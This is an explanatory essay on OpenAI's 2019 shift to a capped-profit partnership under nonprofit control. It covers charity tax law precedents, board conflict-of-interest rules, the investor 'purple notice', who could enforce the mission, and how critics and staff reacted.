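The law on charities as general partners grew out of a case in which the IRS refused an exemption to Plumstead Theatre Society, a nonprofit that had sold stakes in one production to private investors to help pay for it. The courts sided with the theatre. According to the IRS's later summary, it helped the theatre's case that the investors had no control over the nonprofit's activities and no involvement in it. In 1983 IRS lawyers accepted that a charity could be a general partner alongside private investors if the partnership served a charitable purpose and its terms let the charity pursue that purpose rather than the investors' benefit.

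OpenAI's structure resembled Plumstead's in who held control, but OpenAI's limited partners were more involved in the nonprofit. Some were employees who sat on its board, and Hoffman, whose foundation had invested, was also a director.

Revenue Ruling 98-15 is the closest guidance for a charity that moves most of its work into a shared company. In it, the IRS (1998) compared two imaginary hospitals that each formed a company with a for-profit partner. In one case, the hospital chose three of the new company's five directors, the company's governing documents put charitable purposes ahead of the owners' financial benefit, and the hospital kept its tax exemption.

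The other hospital chose three of six directors. It could veto the annual budget, unusually large contracts and the choice of key executives. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) explained that these vetoes were not enough, because with half the votes the hospital could block decisions but could not make the company act charitably, and the governing documents did not require the company to do so. FindLaw's *The IRS Warning to Tax-Exempt Hospitals on Alliances* summarised the ruling as requiring more than 50 per cent control and priority for charitable purposes over maximising profits.

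On paper, OpenAI Nonprofit had stronger control than the successful hospital, because OpenAI's investors had no right to choose any directors. The comparison is weaker on profits. The IRS text *Update on Health Care Joint Venture Arrangements* notes that the owners in both hospital cases took profits in proportion to their shares. OpenAI Nonprofit, however, would receive its residual only after others had reached their caps. The ruling supports OpenAI's control arrangements, but it does not settle whether the division of profits was acceptable for a charity.

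The IRS has been more lenient when a charity puts only part of its assets and activities into a joint company. Reed Smith's *IRS Publishes Ancillary Joint Venture Revenue Ruling* describes a 2004 ruling on such a venture, in which the IRS accepted an equally divided board. OpenAI could hardly have relied on that ruling after moving most of its staff and research into the partnership.

OpenAI's nonprofit told the IRS in its 2020 return that it had taken "extensive steps" to protect its tax exemption. It said that it controlled the general partner and that the partnership agreement gave priority to exempt purposes over "maximizing profits for the other participants". It also said that the partnership could not do anything that would endanger the exemption, and that contracts between the two had to be on market terms or better for the nonprofit. These steps closely follow the examples in the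 IRS's instructions for the form, so the list is better evidence of competent legal drafting than of how the board behaved. The nonprofit also acknowledged that it had no written policy for evaluating joint ventures.

According to the return, in 2020 the partnership reimbursed the nonprofit about $3.9 million for shared facilities and staff and bought $208,690 of assets from it. OpenAI reported both amounts as fair market value.

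### The rules for directors with a financial stake

Keeping the nonprofit in control would achieve little if its directors stood to gain from the partnership's profits. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws already had a rule about such conflicts, but it was lenient. A contract with a director, or with an organisation in which a director had a financial interest, could still be valid if a majority of the disinterested directors knew the material facts and approved it in good faith, or if it was fair to the nonprofit. The interested director could attend the meeting and vote.

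OpenAI announced two stricter rules in March 2019. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the mission and the limited partners' interests "may conflict", including any decision to pay investors and employees. TechCrunch commented that, in theory, the people who controlled the money would have no reason to take it for themselves.

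The board had eight directors, so no more than three could hold stakes, since four would have been half. (The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, which means the board must have amended them by then.)

### The eight directors of March 2019

Three directors, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, worked for the partnership. Four others were certainly on the board: Hoffman; Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology executive.

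Sources disagree about who the eighth board member was. TechCrunch named Sue Yoon on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's page now lists Shivon Zilis instead, with a footnote saying that the list shows the board as of 11 March 2019.

The footnote is almost certainly wrong. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, checked archived web pages and tax returns and found that OpenAI's new homepage, launched that same day, listed Yoon and not Zilis. The charity's returns for 2018 and 2019 also list Yoon, whose LinkedIn profile dates her departure to November 2019. Zilis first appears in the 2020 return. All these records indicate that Yoon, not Zilis, was on the board at the time, though they aren't fully reliable. The 2018 return omits Hoffman, who dates his arrival to March of that year.

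Loeber wondered whether OpenAI had made a mistake in the original post. A later edit is more likely, because TechCrunch reported on the post that day and its list matches the current one except for that name. If Zilis had been a director, someone who was keeping Musk informed about OpenAI would have had a vote on the company a year after he left. The difference does not affect who could vote on a payout, because neither woman had a known stake.

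Brockman and Sutskever were the directors with the clearest financial interest. As senior employees they almost certainly held stakes from the partnership's early days.

Altman had no direct equity. OpenAI later acknowledged on its website that he had an indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund, which had made a small investment before he joined OpenAI full-time. This was presumably the fund that Musk's exhibit lists as investing $10 million. With returns capped at 100 times the investment, the fund could have received up to $1 billion, though Altman's share of it is not public.

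Hoffman's foundation had invested $50 million and could have received up to $5 billion. A charitable foundation cannot pass its gains to its founder, so he would not have become richer, but he would have had good reason to want it to do well.

Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario both worked at OpenAI in 2019, so they could have held employee stakes in the partnership. D'Angelo, McCauley and Yoon had no known interest in it.

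OpenAI did not define "financial stakes" in its announcement, and the result depends heavily on the definition:

| What counts as a stake | Directors with a stake | Allowed by the minority rule? | Directors who could vote on a payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct personal holdings | Brockman, Sutskever | Yes, 2 of 8 | 6 |
| Also holdings through an investment fund | The same two and Altman | Yes, 3 of 8 | 5 |
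| Also holdings of a director's foundation | The same three and Hoffman | No, 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Also any holdings of a spouse | The same four and possibly Karnofsky | No, up to 5 of 8 | 3 or 4 |

If the definition had covered both Altman's fund and Hoffman's foundation, OpenAI would have broken the minority rule on the day it announced the rule, so the definition must have left out at least one of them. If it counted only direct holdings, Altman could have voted on payments to a fund he had an interest in, and Hoffman on payments to his own foundation.

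A narrow definition of a stake is easier to defend for Hoffman, who could not keep the money, than for Altman, because an investor in a fund normally receives a share of its gains. Altman's interest may have been small compared with what Brockman and Sutskever stood to make, but the rule OpenAI announced had no exception for small stakes.

If the voting provisions of the 2016 bylaws still applied, they could also have made a payout harder to approve. A decision needed the votes of a majority of the directors present, and directors who could not vote still counted as present. With all eight present, a payout would have needed five votes. Six eligible directors could have approved it, but four could have done so only if some of their colleagues left the meeting. OpenAI had no profits to distribute in these years, so the board probably never had to take such a vote.

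### What the rules left open

OpenAI had said in advance that payouts involved a conflict, but it did not announce who would decide whether any other decision did. Releasing a product early, accepting a new investor, setting that investor's cap, or merging under the Charter's promise to stop competing could all set the mission against the limited partners' interests. A broad reading of "may conflict" would have barred directors with stakes from almost all votes on strategy, while a narrow one would have let them vote on almost everything except payouts. If the full board chose between those readings, the directors with stakes would have helped decide whether they could vote.

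Every year, the nonprofit's directors had to disclose possible conflicts of interest, and the chief operating officer, Chris Clark, reminded them of the policy and answered their questions. But Clark worked mainly for the related companies, which paid him $302,538 in 2020, while the nonprofit paid him $50,000. This put him in much the same divided position as some of the directors. The nonprofit had no written policy to protect whistleblowers.

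The voting rule also did not cover salaries. Altman could have no stake and still depend on the partnership for his job and standing. In 2020 he earned only $55,108 from the related companies, so the money was unlikely to sway him, but a chief executive has other reasons to approve payouts, such as keeping staff and investors happy. The nonprofit paid Zilis $200,000 that year for about ten hours a week as a director. She had no known stake in the partnership, but OpenAI counted only four of its eight directors as independent, presumably the four it did not pay (Hoffman, Karnofsky, D'Angelo and McCauley). Independent directors were therefore not a majority of the board.

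These four directors each gave the nonprofit an average of three hours a week. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever each spent about ten hours a week on the nonprofit and another 30 on the partnership and related companies. The four, who had the fewest conflicts of interest, would therefore have relied for information about the business on the three who had the most. They also had few staff to ask, since the nonprofit had 11 employees in 2020 and shared some of them with the partnership.

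The board also chose its own members. OpenAI confirmed in the 2020 return that nobody outside the board could elect directors or had to approve its decisions. This kept investors from taking over the charity, but it also meant that nobody outside the board could vote to replace a majority of directors who drifted away from the mission. Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority could remove a director without giving a reason, and OpenAI's announcement did not bar directors with stakes from voting on appointments and removals. On a board of eight, three directors with stakes would have needed only two others to form a majority.

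A departure could also put the board over its limit, because the minority rule set a proportion. Three directors left during 2023 and OpenAI did not replace them, which cut the board from nine members to six. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were then half of the board. If Altman's indirect interest counted as a stake, the board was over its limit in the months before it dismissed him that November.

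Very few people could act if directors ignored the conflict rules. The members of a nonprofit corporation can sometimes sue on its behalf, but OpenAI's only members were its directors. Zilis joined Musk's lawsuit in November 2024 as a member of OpenAI, Inc., but under the 2016 bylaws her membership would have ended when she left the board in March 2023. A donor may be able to sue over the use of a gift, as Musk did, but this would challenge a board vote only indirectly. The IRS could revoke the charity's tax exemption, but that would hurt the charity more than the directors.

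That left the attorneys general of Delaware and California. When the advocacy group Public Citizen suspected, after the events of November 2023, that the for-profit company really controlled the nonprofit, it could only ask California's attorney general to investigate. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law specialists Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, called it "imperative that some government authority remain alert", given how much money was at stake. Horwitz told Transformer that with sums like $150 billion "the law has a way of getting weak", and she was not confident that any authority would act.

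Delaware's attorney general used her power in 2025, when she set conditions for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. One condition was that the nonprofit keep the sole power to appoint the new company's directors (Delaware News, 2025). She was in a strong position because OpenAI wanted a formal statement that she did not object. In an ordinary year, the main public document the nonprofit had to file was its tax return, which does not record how directors voted or which of them had to abstain.

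## What the contracts warned investors of

Investors in OpenAI LP could not choose the directors who controlled their money, and OpenAI warned them in writing that those directors might never pay them. In the March 2019 announcement, OpenAI said that its paperwork for investors and employees began with "big purple boxes" and published a picture of one under the name "Purple Notice". Everyone who signed agreed that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

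### Four versions of the notice

OpenAI reused the notice for years with small changes, and people often quote a later version as if it dated from 2019. The best-known wording comes from the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, which, according to OpenAI's court filing, was formed on 28 December 2022. The notice opens with three warnings set off by asterisks: the investment is high-risk, investors could lose their contribution and see no return, and they would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". A paragraph about the mission, profit and cash follows.

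The advice about donations is more than four years older than that company. It was already the bold headline of the August 2018 term sheet, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. OpenAI had no product or revenue when it first gave the advice, years before ChatGPT became famous at the end of 2022.

The wording of the 2019 notice is harder to establish because OpenAI published it as an image. Below the image, Brockman and Sutskever explained that "general partner" meant the nonprofit and "limited partners" meant investors and employees, so the notice must have used both terms. Not For Private Gain (2025), the group behind the open letter of that April, told the attorneys general of California and Delaware in May that the announcement had reproduced the passages ranking the mission above profit. The clauses on profit and cash appear in both the 2018 term sheet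 and the later agreements, so the 2019 notice almost certainly contained them too. It is less certain that the notice contained the donation sentence, since OpenAI did not put it on every document.

For example, the cover of the agreement that Aestas, LLC (2023) adopted on 10 April 2023 has the paragraph on the mission, profit and cash but none of the three warnings with asterisks. Aestas was an investment vehicle managed by the same small company that had been OpenAI LP's general partner. The warnings were probably left out because many of Aestas's members were OpenAI staff who earned their interests over four years of work. Those members had put in no capital that they could lose or think of as a donation.

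| Warning | Term sheet, August 2018 | Notice, March 2019 | OpenAI Global, formed December 2022 | Aestas, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mission and principles come before profit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There may never be a profit | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI may reinvest all its cash | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |
| View the investment as a donation | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | Not on the cover |

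### What each clause changed

In the 2022 and 2023 versions, the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles takes precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". If an ordinary company's managers gave away a safety technique that competitors would have paid for, its investors might argue that the managers had wasted valuable property. OpenAI's board could answer that its investors had agreed to these priorities. Delaware law allows both limited partnerships and limited liability companies to rewrite their managers' duties in this way.

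But the clause mattered only when the mission and profit conflicted, and the board decided when they did. A board that believed AGI would cost billions could sincerely see almost any profitable product as a way to fund the mission. The clause therefore did much more to free the directors from investors than to discourage them from pursuing commerce.

In the sentence on profit, OpenAI warned investors that the company "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to make one. If an investor later claimed that OpenAI had misled them about its prospects, OpenAI could produce the signed warning. Because the company had no obligation to make a profit, an investor also could not treat the lack of one as a breach of contract.

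According to Courthouse News, Altman told Musk on 6 March 2019 that investors should "never expect a profit". This went further than the notice they signed, which warned that a profit might never come. Investors would have had no reason to negotiate a cap of 100 times their investment if they were sure of getting nothing.

The clause on cash was the harshest because it applied even if OpenAI succeeded. It let the company reinvest "any or all" of its cash flow in research, development and related expenses without any obligation to its members. Shareholders in an ordinary corporation usually cannot demand a dividend either, but the directors owe them a duty and the shareholders can elect new directors, two protections that OpenAI's investors lacked.

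If OpenAI had earned $2 billion a year for ten years and spent it all on computing, its investors would have received nothing. Khosla's firm, with 5 per cent, would have missed out on $1 billion in payouts, and its $5 billion cap would have lost value every year. The nonprofit would have received nothing either, since it was entitled only to what remained after the investors had reached their caps. Investors might even have owed tax on the profits, because a partnership's owners are taxed on their share whether or not they receive it.

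Under the 2023 agreement, members of Aestas needed the company's consent to transfer their interests. When OpenAI organised a sale, the managing company chose the date, the price, the number of units, the sellers and the buyers. The people who could withhold profits could therefore also decide whether members could get their money by selling.

The advice about donations, by contrast, had almost no legal effect. "It would be wise to view" is a recommendation, so an investor who ignored it broke no promise. The advice also did not turn the investment into a gift, since a donor gets nothing back and a first-round investor could collect up to 100 times the sum invested. Birchall, Musk's money manager, testified that after reading the term sheet he had thought "a for-profit asking for donations wasn't realistic". That was a fair forecast of how later investors would behave. The advice was still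 useful to OpenAI as evidence, because an investor would find it difficult to tell a court that nobody had explained the risk.

### What would happen if someone built AGI

Investors could have lost their whole investment if OpenAI kept its Charter's promise to help a rival that was close to building AGI. OpenAI acknowledged this in the announcement, writing that it was willing, "as described in our Charter", to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing. The Charter commits OpenAI to assist such a project, but not to merge with it.

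The announcement's "willing" is weaker than the Charter's "commit", but a merger goes further than assistance. OpenAI could assist a rival and remain a separate company with its investors' claims intact, while a merger could end both the company and those claims. Either way, investors who had accepted that the Charter took priority over their stakes would have had little ground for complaint unless the board had acted in bad faith, for instance by presenting a favour to friends as a merger for safety.

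OpenAI did not explain why money might play a different role after AGI, and the sentence in the notice is compatible with several outcomes. If machines did most economically valuable work, goods might become so cheap that a large fortune would buy little that other people lacked. Governments might tax the gains heavily and share them out. Or money might matter more than ever, because people could no longer earn it by working.

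It also made the investment a strange bet, because investors would do best if OpenAI made enormous profits in an economy that otherwise stayed much the same. If OpenAI failed, they would lose their money, and if it succeeded completely, they would receive a capped sum of uncertain worth.

In March 2019 OpenAI promised the nonprofit the returns above everyone's caps, but did not promise it AGI itself. OpenAI planned to build AGI first and then find a way to earn a return, so investors could expect their payouts to come from AGI.

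The separate treatment of AGI began with OpenAI's Microsoft partnership. When OpenAI announced the partnership in July 2019, it said it intended to license "pre-AGI" technologies. By June 2023, OpenAI's web page on its structure stated explicitly that AGI was excluded from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, and that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. The March 2019 announcement had not said who would make that decision, so the public record of the rule begins about four years after the partnership.

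The board could deny OpenAI's largest backer access to a system by declaring that it met the Charter's definition of AGI. That definition was loose enough for honest directors to disagree about it. The decision would also have affected a great deal of money, so the rule against voting with a financial stake should have applied, although OpenAI had specifically mentioned only decisions about payouts.

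By 2025 Not For Private Gain described the arrangement as a commitment that AGI would "belong exclusively to the nonprofit for the benefit of humanity". This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 plan for repaying investors, unless the nonprofit let the company earn money from AGI until everyone had reached their caps. Excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence would not in itself have stopped the company from earning that money. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who signed the group's letter, discussed what became of the commitment. The programme's summary lists the end of the public's exclusive claim on AGI as the biggest loss of the 2025 restructuring.

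### Contract, disclaimer or filter

OpenAI presented the notice as binding. In 2023 its website described the "primacy of the mission above all" as part of the operating agreement that every investor and employee was subject to. Not For Private Gain quoted that passage to the attorneys general. In November 2023 the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence and dismissing its investors with a cheque for their capped return. In his scenario, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the investors were furious, but "that is what they agreed to, and they had no legal recourse". Under the notice's clause on cash, the board could have withheld even the capped return and spent the money on research.

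The tax returns are better evidence than the website. OpenAI's chief operating officer signed its tax return for 2020 under penalty of perjury. In it, OpenAI still described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", almost three years after announcing that it had investors. That description is defensible only if the investors had given up the right to demand a return. In its filing for 2021, OpenAI repeated its assurance that the partnership agreement put charitable purposes ahead of profit.

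Parts of the notice were nevertheless ordinary. Start-ups routinely warn investors that they could lose their entire investment. Uber, which went public two months after OpenAI's announcement, warned that it might not become profitable. The notice appears on the cover of the Aestas agreement, directly above standard securities warnings in capital letters that no regulator has approved the interests and that the company has not registered them for public sale.

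OpenAI warned investors in its contracts that it might not try to make a profit, whereas an ordinary company warns that it may try and fail. The contracts also allowed managers to put another goal ahead of profit or to keep the profits indefinitely, which no standard risk warning does.

The donation sentence makes more sense as a way of choosing investors. It added nothing legally to the other clauses, and OpenAI had no legal need to publish the purple box. An investor who dismissed the phrase "post-AGI world" would probably have been a difficult partner for this board. In the same post, OpenAI said it felt lucky to have "mission-aligned, impact-focused, helpful investors". The day after the announcement, Irpan, an AI researcher, described a similar process among OpenAI's staff. He wrote that its talk of AGI attracted people who took AGI seriously and put off those who did not, which made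 OpenAI more likely to act on that belief and attract more of them. He thought the effect was real but not very strong.

The warning was a weak filter, though, because people who cared about the mission could accept it as a sacrifice, and people who cared only about money could accept it for a possible 100-fold return. Irpan had no sympathy for venture capitalists who lost their money on OpenAI, since "they knew the risks". Later investors did not treat their money as a donation, and demanded the right to take it back if OpenAI failed to restructure.

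The clauses on mission, profit and cash are most convincingly read as binding. But they bound the investors most firmly, who gave up their usual grounds for complaint. It is much more doubtful that anyone could have held OpenAI to its side of the agreement.

### Who could have enforced the mission

Employees were more promising defenders of the Charter than investors, who had little reason to defend it at their own expense. Employees had signed the same warning, many had joined because of the mission, and they could see what the company was doing.

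By 2023, staff who held units through Aestas had 60 days after leaving to sign a general release of claims against Aestas and its other members. If they did not sign, the company cancelled all their units, including those they had already earned. The release could not cover later misconduct, or payouts that the company had failed to make through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It could cover almost any other claim about the company up to the day they left.

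Former staff who signed kept a right to money but little else. They could not vote or inspect the company's books. Once a year, at their own expense, they could have an independent accounting firm check whether they had received every payout due to them. The firm could tell them only that result, which would not have helped them find out whether OpenAI was following its Charter. The company could buy them out at fair market value whenever it chose.

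The signature page also shows that the members' consent could mean little in practice. Altman signed the April 2023 agreement, which replaced an earlier one, as chief executive of the managing company. He then signed again for the members, because that company held their power of attorney. Such powers are common in partnerships and funds, and OpenAI presumably wanted to avoid collecting hundreds of signatures. But the mission's priority therefore rested on documents that management could sign on the members' behalf.

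Donors were not parties to the company's agreements. OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) asked the court to reject Musk's claims for breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. Those claims concerned his gifts to the nonprofit and what its leaders had told him, and he did not need the purple notice to make them. The trial did not settle the notice's legal effect, because the jury's advisory verdict was based on timing. The judge adopted that verdict as her own, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

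That left the attorneys general, who had not signed the notice and could act on it only indirectly. Not For Private Gain set out the reasoning. The company had changed its duties by contract to match the nonprofit's, and the nonprofit's board fully controlled the company. The attorneys general could hold that board to its charitable purpose, so they could reach the company through it. The contract was necessary because the company's managers would otherwise have owed a duty to investors as well, and full control was necessary because the board could otherwise have told a regulator that the decision was not its to make.

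The group's argument follows from the ordinary law of charities, although the group was campaigning against the restructuring and so had a motive to describe the old duty as strong. In practice, a breach would have been hard to prove, because an attorney general would have had to show that the directors had betrayed the mission, not merely that they had a commercial plan for achieving it.

No attorney general brought such a case over the notice, but both set conditions for the restructuring of October 2025. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), signed by both sides, records OpenAI's commitments about its new structure. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 concessions to the two states. The most important, in its view, was that directors must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. That is narrower than the purple notice,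 which put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. But this time OpenAI made its promises to a public authority, which had no stake in the profits.

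## How outsiders and staff reacted, 2019 to early 2020

OpenAI announced the partnership a month after presenting GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in coherent prose. It had released only a weaker version of the model because it feared misuse. Many machine-learning researchers already thought that OpenAI sought too much publicity for its work, and some saw the new company as another bid for attention.

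Irpan wrote his assessment on 12 March 2019 but kept it mostly to himself until 2020, because "lots of people were yelling" and he didn't want to join in. The yelling is weak evidence of how many people objected. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI, a post titled *OpenAI LP* that linked to the announcement drew no comments.

### The promise of 2015

The simplest complaint was that OpenAI had departed from its founding statement. TechCrunch quoted the founders' statement that their research would be "free from financial obligations" and added, "That doesn't leave a lot of room for interpretation!" It asked how OpenAI differed from the "megacorps" it had set out to counter if financial return now influenced its decisions. The contrast with OpenAI's original aims sharpened in July, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. Kahn (2019) recalled in Fortune that OpenAI had begun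 as a "valiant stand" against the idea that giant corporations must control powerful new technology.

Some people were bothered less by the broken promise than by the loss of a rare kind of organisation, which even the strictest cap would not have prevented. As Irpan described their view, there were already plenty of for-profit AI companies and very few non-profit ones, and OpenAI's change left one fewer.

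OpenAI replied that it had committed itself to a mission, not to a legal form. In the announcement, it wrote that the mission came first "even with respect to OpenAI LP's structure". Brockman was blunter in an interview with Kelsey Piper of Vox, which Martin Levine quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a magazine for people who run charities. Brockman said a nonprofit was great for having a pure mission, but "not enough gets done" in one, while "too much gets done" in a for-profit.

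TechCrunch suggested another defence, apparently as a joke, that perhaps being profitable was a way of being free from financial obligations. This has some merit, since the first investors had signed away any right to demand a return. But the founders had also written that they were free of any "need" to generate a return, and a laboratory that has to attract billions from investors has that need even if those investors can't demand a return.

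The appeal to the mission is incomplete in a similar way. In 2015 the founders had said they could focus on benefiting people because they were free of financial obligations. When OpenAI gave up that freedom, the public lost one of its reasons to trust the laboratory, even if the goal was the same. OpenAI offered the profit cap, the voting rules and the purple notice as substitutes, so the debate turned to whether those would work.

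Levine saw OpenAI's retreat from openness as part of the same change. Brockman had told Vox that "everyone having access to everything isn't actually guaranteed to have a good outcome". Levine objected that a corporate board, rather than the community, would now decide what to share. The timing weakens his argument, since OpenAI had said in its Charter, eleven months before it announced any investors, that it expected to publish less. Still, a company with something to sell has an extra reason to keep its research private, and outsiders could no longer tell whether OpenAI was withholding work to avoid bad outcomes or to protect its business.

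### The cap

TechCrunch wrote that some people thought the limit on returns was a limit "in name only". Vice's *OpenAI's Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit* was harsher, describing an organisation that existed in part "to enrich venture capitalist investors", with "extremely modest" caps. In an earlier article for Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), Ruth McCambridge put "only" in ironic quotation marks when she reported that investors could earn up to 100 times their money.

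Piper replied in Vox with the example of Jeff Bezos, who reportedly invested $250,000 in Google in 1998. If he had kept the shares, they would have been worth more than $3 billion by 2019, a return of 12,000 times. Under OpenAI's cap he would have received $25 million, less than 1 per cent of the total, and the rest would have gone to the public.

The example makes the cap look better than it was, because Google was still tiny when Bezos invested. Irpan gave a more balanced description. He thought an early investor might make about 100 times their money from "a really good startup", but more from "a stupidly amazing startup".

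He also reported a worry that OpenAI, having just turned from a nonprofit into something else, might change again and raise the cap from 100 times to 1,000 times.

OpenAI had a partial answer, having written that it expected to give later investors a lower multiple. But it did not promise this, and it said in the same post that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". The nonprofit's board would have to approve any change, but it was also responsible for an organisation that needed more money. A critic could therefore accept Piper's points about Google and still doubt that the limit would last.

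### Investors and the research

Futurism's *The AI Nonprofit Elon Musk Founded and Quit Is Now For-Profit* predicted that OpenAI might face pressure to earn revenue for its new investors "rather than stick solely to its stated mission". TechCrunch expected OpenAI to keep publishing important papers, but thought readers would now be "much more justified in attributing a profit motive" to them. Vice concluded that nobody had ever been able to rely on venture capitalists to better humanity.

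Irpan described a fear that OpenAI would change gradually. He wrote that culture "grows organically and bleeds organically", and that people worried the partnership was the first step towards OpenAI "turning into something it shouldn't be". They also worried that the directors with financial stakes, although in a minority, might use their wealth to take over the board's decisions. Neither Irpan nor the other writers claimed that an investor would order OpenAI to drop a safety project.

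To reassure people, policy director Jack Clark told TechCrunch by email that Sutskever and Brockman led OpenAI on research and technology, "with Sam helping out on other aspects of management". He added that they had all worked together for some time, so the change wasn't "much of a shift internally". This was good evidence of continuity but did little to answer the worry about money. Sutskever and Brockman were the directors with the clearest financial interest in the partnership, while Altman, whose role Clark played down, had no direct stake.

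Brockman gave a stronger answer in July, after the Microsoft investment. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". He said it would license some of its work to pay for building AGI, but if a licence was contrary to the mission, "we won't do it".

That was a plausible account of OpenAI's legal position, given what the investors of 2019 had signed. But OpenAI also needed new investors. When Altman said in October that it would need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised, Vanian remarked that Microsoft's billion was "merely petty cash" by comparison. OpenAI had to give the next backers a reason to invest, and the purple notice gave it no protection from people who could decline to. Futurism's prediction was most convincing on this point, which neither Clark nor Brockman addressed.

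Irpan doubted that profit and caution were incompatible. He pointed out that the machine-learning labs at all the big technology companies had groups working on the consequences of their research for society, and he saw no reason why a company could not also care about threats to human existence: "You can't make money if you're dead." When he published the post in 2020, he added that profit does make coordination much harder. A company can want to avoid a disaster and still gain by moving a little faster than its rivals, and if they all reason that way, each takes risks that none of them wanted.

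In one online discussion of AI risk, a participant suggested that commercial pressure might make OpenAI safer. Customers mostly pay for tools that do a particular job, so a company that needed revenue might put less effort into building a general intelligence. The participant thought this was a weak consideration. The argument also depends on the critics' main point, that investors' money would change what OpenAI worked on.

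### The charity's name and money

People who worked with charities had a more specific complaint. McCambridge noted that some members of the nonprofit's board could have a financial interest in the company, and jokingly called this "partial inurement". Inurement is the tax-law term for a charity's earnings going to insiders, which the law forbids in any amount. OpenAI could have replied that the directors' gains would come from the partnership's profits, not the charity's own earnings. That would be a respectable legal answer if the charity had received a fair deal when its staff and research moved to the partnership.

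A month later, Levine went further and argued that OpenAI should give up its nonprofit status. He thought it had no structure to protect its mission in the future, and therefore no assurance that its work would serve the public good "as the public defines it". Brockman's earlier interview with Vox gave this argument some support. He called "representative governance" a gap in the structure that OpenAI wanted to fill, and said that AGI should not be "just a Silicon Valley thing". He also said OpenAI wanted broad input on how to get the right people represented, implying that it did not yet know how.

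But many respectable charities would fail Levine's standard, since their boards commonly choose their own successors and the public has no vote on what they do. His remedy might also have made matters worse, because the attorneys general had authority over the company only through the charity.

Clark responded to people who felt ambushed by saying that OpenAI had been talking to "everyone involved" for more than a year, "so everyone was aware". That may have been true of the staff, directors and prospective investors. But those talks would not have helped a small donor who had given money to a research charity, or taxpayers, who had subsidised such gifts through the tax deduction for charitable giving.

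Neither article in Nonprofit Quarterly discussed what the partnership had paid for the charity's research or whether donors had agreed to the change, although similar questions later became central to the legal challenges. Part of the reason may be that the early coverage got the structure slightly wrong. The nonprofit survived and controlled the new company, but McCambridge wrote that OpenAI would "cease being a nonprofit", and Futurism called it "legally a for-profit company". OpenAI could easily rebut these claims by pointing to the nonprofit, without explaining what the nonprofit had received.

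### Talk of AGI as a sales pitch

OpenAI had justified its cap by saying that, if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it would owe to investors. TechCrunch compared this to "offering great terms on Martian real estate", and added that nobody was close to achieving AGI or even properly understanding it. It said it was a matter of opinion whether OpenAI's statement came from "confidence workers, or merely confident ones".

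Vice cited experts who considered AGI a myth based on false or unprovable assumptions about intelligence, and it expected the hype to serve OpenAI's financial interests. It described OpenAI's results so far as "incremental wins" and said the Dota software won "by basically cheating". It also cited a survey by the London investment firm MMC, which found that 40 per cent of European start-ups classified as AI companies used no AI. That figure had little relevance to OpenAI, which, as Vice acknowledged, did work on real AI.

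*OpenAI Under Fire*, a 2020 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that critics called the 100-fold limit on returns a ploy to encourage exaggerated expectations. A promise to pay investors no more than 100 times their money could lead them to think such a return was realistic.

Irpan thought that the two sides were arguing past each other. OpenAI's supporters kept explaining its reasoning to critics who already understood it but did not think OpenAI believed it. The critics took the reasoning for "a front to hide their true goal of staying financially solvent". He thought this happened because each side assumed that other people thought the way it did. The critics could not imagine that anyone sincerely expected AGI soon, and the supporters had the same trouble believing that anyone sincerely ruled it out for 50 years.

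He partly sympathised with the distrust. People who had worked in machine learning for a long time had presumably seen companies mislead investors, and OpenAI's behaviour looked much the same from outside. He wrote that nobody was obliged to take the company "at face value".

There is now good evidence that the belief was real. Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, an investigation for MIT Technology Review, that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Their estimates differed widely and most treated the vote as fun, but half the laboratory thought AGI likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. Irpan gave a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 when he wrote his post, and changed the date to 2035 before he published it. He was therefore far more doubtful than half of OpenAI's staff, but he thought that many of the reasonable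 people who expected AGI within ten years worked there.

Even if OpenAI believed its claims, it could still have exaggerated its prospects. When it announced the Microsoft partnership, it wrote without qualification that the two companies would build a computing platform "which will scale to AGI". The purple notice was far more modest, but investors and employees signed that, while the public mostly saw the announcements.

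### The case for going ahead

Vice mentioned a Wired report that OpenAI had made the change to compete with corporate laboratories such as DeepMind. This was also the defenders' main argument, and even TechCrunch accepted much of it. TechCrunch wrote that outspending global corporations is hard, and that if anyone could achieve AGI, it would probably be people with large budgets and enormous computing resources. Sutskever had made the same argument on Reddit that day.

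Irpan found that the people who thought the move made sense mostly gave AGI a serious chance in the near future, perhaps as little as 5 per cent. They saw the for-profit company as a necessary evil. Without capital, they thought, OpenAI would have no credible chance of building AGI and no "seat at the table" when governments decided what to do about it. A rich corporation, which might have no charter or profit cap, would then make the important choices instead.

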